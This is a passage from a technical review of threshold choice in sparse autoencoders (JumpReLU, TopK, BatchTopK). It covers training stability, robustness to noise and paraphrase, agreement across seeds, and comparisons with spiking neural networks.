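The best thresholds differ when features interfere. Suppose that a fraction q of a latent's borderline activations are false, meaning that its feature is absent and the other latents already reconstruct the input. Activating the latent adds θ² to the squared error in these cases and removes θ² in the others. The average benefit is (1 − 2q)θ². Setting this equal to λ gives

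θ = √(λ / (1 − 2q))

| False share of borderline activations, q | Best threshold with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 |

A global threshold of 0.5 would remove useful activations from the first latent and keep harmful ones in the third. In a real dictionary, q would change with the threshold, but latents with more interference would still need higher thresholds.

BatchTopK can partly make up for this during training. Lowering a latent's encoder bias raises its effective threshold, but also makes its genuine activations too small. Changing the length of its decoder direction works better, because halving the latent's pre-activations and doubling that length doubles the effective threshold without changing the reconstruction. Implementations that keep every decoder direction at length 1 don't allow this.

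The near-tie in *SynthSAEBench* therefore doesn't show that separate thresholds are unnecessary, especially since its features are so similar in strength. JumpReLU's advantage in sparse probing at high L0 is weak evidence that separate thresholds help.

### Do learned thresholds find the right L0?

A fixed count is convenient only if the experimenter knows a good value for k. The JumpReLU dictionaries in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy experiments settled near the true L0 on their own, and L1 dictionaries do so more consistently.

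For example, suppose the features point in perpendicular directions and have strengths between 0.8 and 1.2 when present. Dropping the weakest genuine activation would add 0.8² = 0.64 to the squared error, so any λ below 0.64 preserves all of them. Surplus activations increase the total loss for any positive λ. The best L0 is therefore the true number of features for every λ between 0 and 0.64.

Language models show no such plateau in the range Bussmann and colleagues tested. To reach an L0 of about 64, 32 and 16 on GPT-2, they set the JumpReLU sparsity coefficient to 0.0008, 0.0018 and 0.004, so each halving of L0 required slightly more than doubling the coefficient. On Gemma 2 2B they used 0.001, 0.005 and 0.02. L0 was less sensitive to the coefficient there, but it still changed throughout the range.

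A plateau could exist at a higher L0, perhaps around 200 to 300, where sparse probing worked best on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Real features also overlap and vary continuously in strength, which could reduce a plateau to a slight flattening of the curve.

The quadratic penalty and the *SynthSAEBench* controller would hide any plateau in L0, because both force L0 to a number chosen in advance. An experimenter could first train a few dictionaries with an ordinary sparsity penalty, using a different coefficient for each, and look for a range of coefficients over which L0 hardly changes. The L0 in that range could then serve as the target or as k for BatchTopK.

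### A collapse when thresholds began to learn

Learned thresholds may also make training unstable. The most detailed evidence comes from *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026). Each latent in these autoencoders can be positive or negative, so a single latent can represent both ends of a scale. Two thresholds bound a dead zone around zero, where the latent is inactive. The thresholds are trained with a penalty on how far a pre-activation lies outside the dead zone and with an auxiliary reconstruction loss. Neither needs a surrogate gradient, so the experiment is evidence about learned thresholds in general.

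Wieciech and colleagues trained these dictionaries at three sites in each of two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, and froze the thresholds for the first 18% of training. Training had no problems at five of the six sites, but dictionaries with 32,768 latents collapsed on the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B. At an L0 of 64, they explained none of the variance on average, while every other design explained at least 99%.

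To find the cause, they trained 12 more dictionaries at that site with the same number of latents, one random seed and a starting threshold of 0.5. The runs covered three sparsity coefficients and four set-ups. Three set-ups froze the thresholds for 0, 40,000 or 80,000 of the 450,000 steps, and the fourth combined the longest freeze with a weaker auxiliary loss. All 12 runs collapsed, so neither changing the length of the freeze nor weakening the auxiliary loss prevents collapse at this site.

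In the six runs with an 80,000-step freeze, the loss reached three times its earlier level within four steps of unfreezing. This timing suggests that threshold learning was the trigger, but the search for a rise in the loss began at the unfreezing step, so it would have assigned the same date to a disturbance that began slightly earlier. In the other six runs, the search began too late to date the onset precisely. Keeping the thresholds frozen for a whole run would be a more direct test, but none of the 12 runs did this.

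None of the 12 runs tested the proposed remedy either. Every 12,500 steps, the training procedure gives dead latents new weights, and an optional setting also resets their thresholds to the starting value. The evidence for this setting comes from other runs at the same site. The table shows the closest comparisons, all with an 80,000-step freeze. "Degraded" means a smaller but lasting rise in the loss.

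| Latents | Starting threshold | Threshold resets | Collapsed | Degraded | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.5 | Off | 17 | 0 | 7 |
| 32,768 | 0.5 | On | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 16,384 | 0.001 | Off | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 16,384 | 0.001 | On | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The records for the larger dictionaries with resets cover only 200,000 steps, but most collapses without resets began soon after step 80,000, so the difference is probably real.

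The explanation is less clear. Wieciech and colleagues suggest that the instability arises through dead latents, and a revived latent could do damage if it kept a threshold suited to its old direction. But training revives latents at steps 75,000 and 87,500, not in the four steps after 80,000. The thresholds are also frozen at their starting values until step 80,000, so resetting them before then would change nothing. The setting may reset other parameters, or the runs may differ in some unreported way.

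Resetting the thresholds of revived latents still seems sensible in a JumpReLU dictionary that uses resampling. On the MLP output of Pythia-1B, resets left the share of variance explained unchanged at 74.1% and the share of dead latents at 0.8%. The paper's advice to combine resets with a small starting threshold is riskier, because lowering the starting threshold from 0.1 to 0.001 on the same MLP output raised the share of dead latents from 0.8% to 27%.

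### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares thresholds learned separately for each latent, thresholds that hold each latent at a target rate, and a single global threshold in otherwise identical dictionaries. *SynthSAEBench* would suit this experiment because the true frequency of every feature is known, but its features should first vary more in strength so that separate thresholds could outperform a global one.

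All versions should have the same average L0 and the same ordinary encoder gradients. The target-rate rule should be tested in two forms, one with the same target for every latent and one that sets each latent's target to the true frequency of the feature it matches best. If only the first does badly, the problem is the uniform target rather than the rule. The experiment should score common and rare features separately, since a good average could hide the loss of one group.

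## Robustness to noise, perturbed inputs and retraining

So far, a good threshold has been one that gives accurate reconstructions at a sensible L0. Researchers who use latents to interpret a model also need those latents to be stable, which can mean stable under noise, under perturbed inputs or across retraining.

A dictionary is stable under random noise if small random disturbances rarely change which latents are active. It is stable under chosen input changes if small edits to the text, such as replacing a word with a synonym, leave mostly the same latents active. Training runs agree if dictionaries trained from different random seeds learn the same latents and activate them on the same inputs.

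A dictionary can have one of these properties without the others. For example, an ordinary dictionary contains no randomness after training, so the same activation vector always activates the same latents, but retraining it from another seed can produce many different latents.

### A small change near the threshold

Suppose a JumpReLU latent has threshold θ = 1, and two almost identical inputs give it pre-activations of 0.98 and 1.02. It outputs 0 for the first and 1.02 for the second, so the outputs differ by about 25 times as much as the pre-activations. A ReLU latent would output 0.98 and 1.02.

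If this latent represents legal disputes, a researcher would conclude that one text is about a legal dispute and the other isn't. The output of 1.02 doesn't show how close the decision was unless the researcher looks up the threshold. Noise makes the latent unreliable even on a single input. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.02 were added to the pre-activation, the latent would fire for the 0.98 input about 16% of the time, and two readings of that input would differ 27% of the time.

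The training loss does little to keep inputs from falling close to a latent's threshold. Once the threshold has settled, the loss on these borderline inputs is on average about the same whether the latent is active or not, so a dictionary can have a very low loss and still give unstable readings.

### Noise in spiking networks

In *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks*, Gygax and Zenke trained networks with three hidden layers to recognise spoken digits, half with neurons that fired at random and half with deterministic neurons. Over six random starting points, average test accuracy was 85.1% for the noisy networks and 84.3% for the deterministic ones. Individual runs varied by about one percentage point, so the two kinds were about equally accurate.

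Gygax and Zenke then swapped the test conditions. Networks trained with noise did just as well without it, but deterministic networks did poorly when their neurons fired at random.

The noisy networks had a larger lead on validation data, 97.2% to 94.7%. Gygax and Zenke suggest that noise may work like dropout, a training method that randomly disables units so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Alternatively, the noise may average out some of the surrogate gradient's bias, because each pass produces a different pattern of spikes.

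A network can also learn to reduce the effect of noise. When the task was to reproduce an exact pattern of spikes, the neurons fired more regularly as training progressed. Larger weights can have this effect because they move the potentials further from the threshold while the noise stays the same size.

### Noise in dictionaries

Zachary Baker and Yuxiao Li ran a comparable experiment on dictionaries in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*. They passed the same token through a dictionary twice, adding Gaussian noise to the pre-activations before the dictionary selected its active latents. They then measured the overlap between the two selections, which is the number of latents active in both passes divided by the number active in at least one. The noise scale given here is the initial value, because the dictionaries could adjust it during training.

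| Noise scale | TopK overlap | TopK variance explained | JumpReLU L0 | JumpReLU overlap | JumpReLU variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 90.0% | 270 | 1 | 92.1% |
| 0.050 | 0.29 | 74.9% | 270 | 0.71 | 78.5% |
| 0.135 | 0.17 | 61.1% | 268 | 0.72 | 70.7% |
| 0.223 | 0.11 | 47.1% | 331 | 0.55 | 63.5% |
| 0.368 | 0.09 | 35.1% | 203 | 0.32 | 46.7% |
| 0.607 | 0.08 | 25.2% | 122 | 0.26 | 34.0% |

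The TopK dictionaries always kept 256 latents, but noise changed which ones. Even at the lowest noise level, two passes shared only about 45% of their latents. At the highest level, the overlap was barely above the 0.067 expected from choosing latents at random. BatchTopK did no better at most noise levels.

JumpReLU chose its latents more consistently, but strong noise pushed its L0 away from the target of 256. At the lowest noise level, two passes shared about 83% of their latents.

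Many pre-activations lie close to the TopK cutoff, which explains much of the difference. In a TopK dictionary trained without noise, the median gap between the 256th and 257th largest pre-activations was 0.0001, so even the weakest noise was about 500 times larger. A JumpReLU latent is active whenever its pre-activation exceeds its threshold, regardless of the other latents, and that threshold can rise until noise alone rarely activates the latent. In one noisy TopK dictionary, by contrast, 24% of the selected latents were active only because of noise.

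These dictionaries used an eighth of their latents on every token, far more than usual, and came from one layer of a very small language model. The exact overlaps may therefore not apply to larger dictionaries.

The experiment also directly tested training dictionaries with noise, with discouraging results. Even the weakest noise reduced JumpReLU's explained variance from 92.1% to 78.5%. The spiking classifiers may have tolerated noise better because they only had to identify the right digit and could combine evidence from many neurons and time steps. A dictionary has to reconstruct every entry of the activation vector from a single set of noisy latents.

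But Baker and Li kept the noise on when they measured reconstruction, so their results don't show how well the dictionaries would work without it. Training with weaker noise and removing it afterwards, as Gygax and Zenke did, has so far only been proposed for dictionaries.

### Moving potentials away from the threshold

Another spiking method, *MPD-SGR* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), reduces the number of potentials near the threshold. The paper starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which indicates how much a small input change can raise the loss. In a spiking network, this gradient passes only through neurons whose potentials lie in the surrogate's window, so having fewer potentials there should make the network less sensitive to such changes.

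They treat the potentials in each channel of a layer as Gaussian, with mean μ measured from the threshold and standard deviation σ. If the window extends a distance γ on either side of the threshold, the share of potentials inside it is

Ω = Φ((μ + γ)/σ) − Φ((μ − γ)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. With γ = 1 and σ = 0.5, a channel whose potentials average 1 below the threshold has half of them in the window. Lowering the average to 1.5 below the threshold reduces the share to 16%. The training loss becomes

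L = L_task + η · (average Ω over layers, channels and time steps)

where η sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 for the same network under three training methods. The last two columns come from standard tests that look for small, harmful changes to each image.

| Training method | Clean images | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Chosen changes, weaker test | Chosen changes, stronger test |
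|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight regularisation (baseline) | 72.8% | 49.9% | 24.7% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Sparse-gradient training | 66.8% | 61.4% | 47.5% | 16.2% | 8.0% |
| MPD-SGR | 70.4% | 64.2% | 53.0% | 34.5% | 9.0% |

MPD-SGR lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.4 percentage points but more than doubled accuracy under Gaussian noise. It protected much less against adversarial perturbations. In the stronger adversarial test, the network still misclassified 91% of images, so robustness to random noise is weak evidence of robustness to the worst small perturbation.

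### How a test can overstate robustness

Adversarial tests usually use the gradient to find an input change that makes the network fail. If the gradient is uninformative, the test may find nothing even though harmful changes exist, and the network looks more robust than it is. Spiking networks are especially prone to this because their gradient depends on which surrogate the tester uses.

The surrogate used in training isn't necessarily a good choice for measuring sensitivity to the input. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that its purpose is to optimise the network's parameters. If the surrogate is too narrow, most of the gradient vanishes, and if it is too wide, the gradient no longer follows the real changes in the loss.

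*Attacking the Spike* (2022) found that the choice of surrogate greatly affected the results of robustness tests, although a surrogate's exact shape often matters little in training. The surrogate that performed worst varied between experiments. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that testing only with the training surrogate can give a "false sense of security", and instead reports worst-case results over several surrogates.

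A similar problem affects spiking networks that learn by local rules instead of full backpropagation. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) concludes that standard gradient-based tests may overestimate these networks' robustness, because some local rules replace the true backward path with random matrices.

*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found that some spiking networks with no special defence did about as well as several defended ones, and attributes this to sparse input gradients. Sparse gradients can mean that a network is less sensitive to its input, but they also give a gradient-based test less information to work with, so a low failure rate alone doesn't show which is the cause.

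MPD-SGR raises the same concern, since its penalty is designed to shrink the gradient. But at least part of the improvement is real, because the method also improved accuracy under random noise, which doesn't depend on the gradient. It also helped against image changes that Jiang, Jiang and colleagues had found using a separate network.

Gradient-based tests could also mislead researchers who study sparse dictionaries. JumpReLU's ordinary derivative is zero for every inactive latent, so it can't show which latents are close to switching on. A safer way to measure stability is to run the dictionary before and after a change and compare which latents are active.

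### Rewording the text

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) measures how paraphrasing a text affects activations in one of Google's public Gemma Scope dictionaries. It defines a latent's margin as its pre-activation minus its threshold. Of the 9,174 activations tested, 918 had the smallest margins (below 0.196), and 61.8% of those disappeared after paraphrasing.

Paraphrasing lowered the average pre-activation in this group by about 0.43, taking the average margin from 0.096 to −0.338. This drop is more than twice the width of the group's margin range, and it left the latents well below the threshold on average. Some decline is expected, because the study selected cases in which the latent was active on the original text. Even so, widening the margin by a few hundredths would preserve few of these activations.

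In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym, and measured how many of the most active latents stayed the same.

| Language model | Dictionary | Latents | Overlap after one synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU | 16,000 | 73.4% |
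| Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU | 65,000 | 70.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | JumpReLU | 16,000 | 71.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | JumpReLU | 131,000 | 68.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | TopK | 131,000 | 66.2% |

On both Gemma models, the overlap was slightly lower for the larger dictionary. The TopK result comes from a different language model, so the table can't show whether learned thresholds are more stable than a fixed count.

Li and colleagues also tested whether synonyms could switch particular latents on or off, and found that they never did. But they chose the latents with the highest or lowest activations on each text, many of which would have been far from their thresholds, so borderline latents may still switch often. The overlap compares a fixed number of top-ranked latents, so it also counts changes in rank among latents that stayed active.

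One deliberately chosen token reduced the overlap much further, to about 20 to 30%, but simple classifiers could usually still detect the text's broad subject from the language model's own activations.

Synonyms and paraphrases can change the meaning slightly, so even a perfect dictionary wouldn't always keep exactly the same latents active. An experimenter could separate these changes from threshold effects by recording how far each pre-activation moved. A large movement means the encoder responded to the change in the model's activations, while a small movement that switches a latent suggests that the threshold caused the switch.

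### Training again from another seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), dictionaries with 131,000 latents, trained with different seeds on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. TopK dictionaries depended more on the seed than ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent reappeared across dictionaries trained separately on GPT-2. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK dictionaries from different seeds. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in that run. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it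 reappeared in at most 5%. The table compares dictionaries with 16,384 latents.

| Dictionary | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
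| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

TopK and JumpReLU were about equally stable at an L0 near 30. As L0 rose, TopK became less stable while JumpReLU hardly changed. When both explained 90.2% of the variance, TopK had three times as many unstable latents, although JumpReLU needed a higher L0 to explain that much. BatchTopK was almost identical to TopK.

This is the best evidence so far that learned thresholds help training runs agree, but it doesn't show which surrogate gradient to use. The most stable dictionaries were ReLU dictionaries trained with L1, which use no surrogate gradient. All runs saw the training data in the same order, so the figures probably overstate how well fully independent runs would agree.

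Training for longer didn't remove the unstable latents. In the main TopK experiment, their share levelled off near 8% after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the individual latents differed between runs but together occupied much the same subspace of the activation space. Different runs seem to represent the same region of that space in different ways.

The effect also appeared in artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. If this also happens in language models, a better threshold estimate would not fix it, because several sets of latents describe the plane about equally well.

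In the GPT-2 dictionaries, removing randomly chosen unstable latents damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable ones. This is compatible with Delisle and Tan's finding that few of the most influential TopK latents on GPT-2 had a match in another run, because a random sample can easily miss a few very influential latents.

Two runs may learn similar directions but use them on different inputs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) matched the latents of TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M across runs. The matched decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the overlap between the sets of active latents was only 0.40. On average, about 23 of the 40 latents active on a token in one run had their counterparts active in the other.

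They also prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable activations, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents. Allowing latents to take negative values raised the overlap to 0.63 but made reconstruction slightly worse. Adding a more powerful encoder and a penalty on overlapping directions gave the best reconstruction but an overlap of only 0.38.

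Learned thresholds can cause the same kind of disagreement. If two runs learn the same latent with thresholds of 1 and 1.05, an input that gives it a pre-activation of 1.02 activates it only in the first run. Researchers comparing JumpReLU dictionaries should therefore check both the decoder directions and which latents activate.

### Could a margin penalty stabilise a dictionary?

Dictionary training could use a penalty similar to the one in MPD-SGR, by adding to the loss the share of inputs whose pre-activations lie within some distance of a latent's threshold. In the example with θ = 1, the penalty might move the pre-activations from 0.98 and 1.02 to 0.8 and 1.2. Small disturbances would then no longer switch the latent on or off.

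The penalty would also remove the examples that train the threshold. Under DeepMind's settings, if a latent had an example in its window in about one batch in three, a tenfold drop in the density in that window would reduce this to about one in 25. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues note the same danger in spiking networks, where having too few potentials in the window hinders learning.

A spiking network can lose the training signal for its hidden weights, whereas a dictionary loses only the signal for its thresholds when only its thresholds are trained. Losing that signal does no harm if a threshold already lies in a wide gap between false and genuine activations, because moving the threshold within the gap has no effect.

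The penalty can create a gap in the wrong place, because it pushes each pre-activation away from the current threshold whether or not the latent should be active. If the threshold lay between pre-activations of 0.98 and 1.02, and the latent should be inactive for both, the penalty would raise the higher one and leave fewer examples to correct the threshold. The penalty should therefore start only after the thresholds have settled.

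A dictionary could also lower the penalty without becoming more robust. A dead latent has no pre-activations near its threshold, so the penalty could favor dead latents. Doubling a latent's encoder weights, bias and threshold while halving its decoder vector would double every margin without changing when the latent fires. Keeping decoder vectors at length 1 prevents this rescaling, and a minimum activation frequency would discourage dead latents.

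*Flat oceans* (2026) tested a penalty of this kind on small ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits. The penalty moved pre-activations away from zero, where a ReLU unit switches on. With the stronger penalty, it took changes 10 to 100 times larger to switch a unit, but the size of change that visibly affected the output stayed the same. The penalty also made the weights larger and the fit worse.

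A JumpReLU unit's output jumps when the unit switches on, while a ReLU unit's does not, so a wider margin might help a JumpReLU dictionary more than a ReLU network. I found no experiments with margin penalties on dictionaries, so the case for using them there rests on analogy. A first test could add the penalty late in training and compare the result with an ordinary dictionary at the same L0. It should measure reconstruction, dead latents, how paraphrasing the input affects the latents, and agreement between seeds. It should also use synthetic data to check that the stable latents match true features.

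A researcher can also account for unstable latents without retraining by reporting each activation's margin alongside its value. In the Gemma Scope example, this would flag the 10% of activations that disappeared 62% of the time after paraphrasing.
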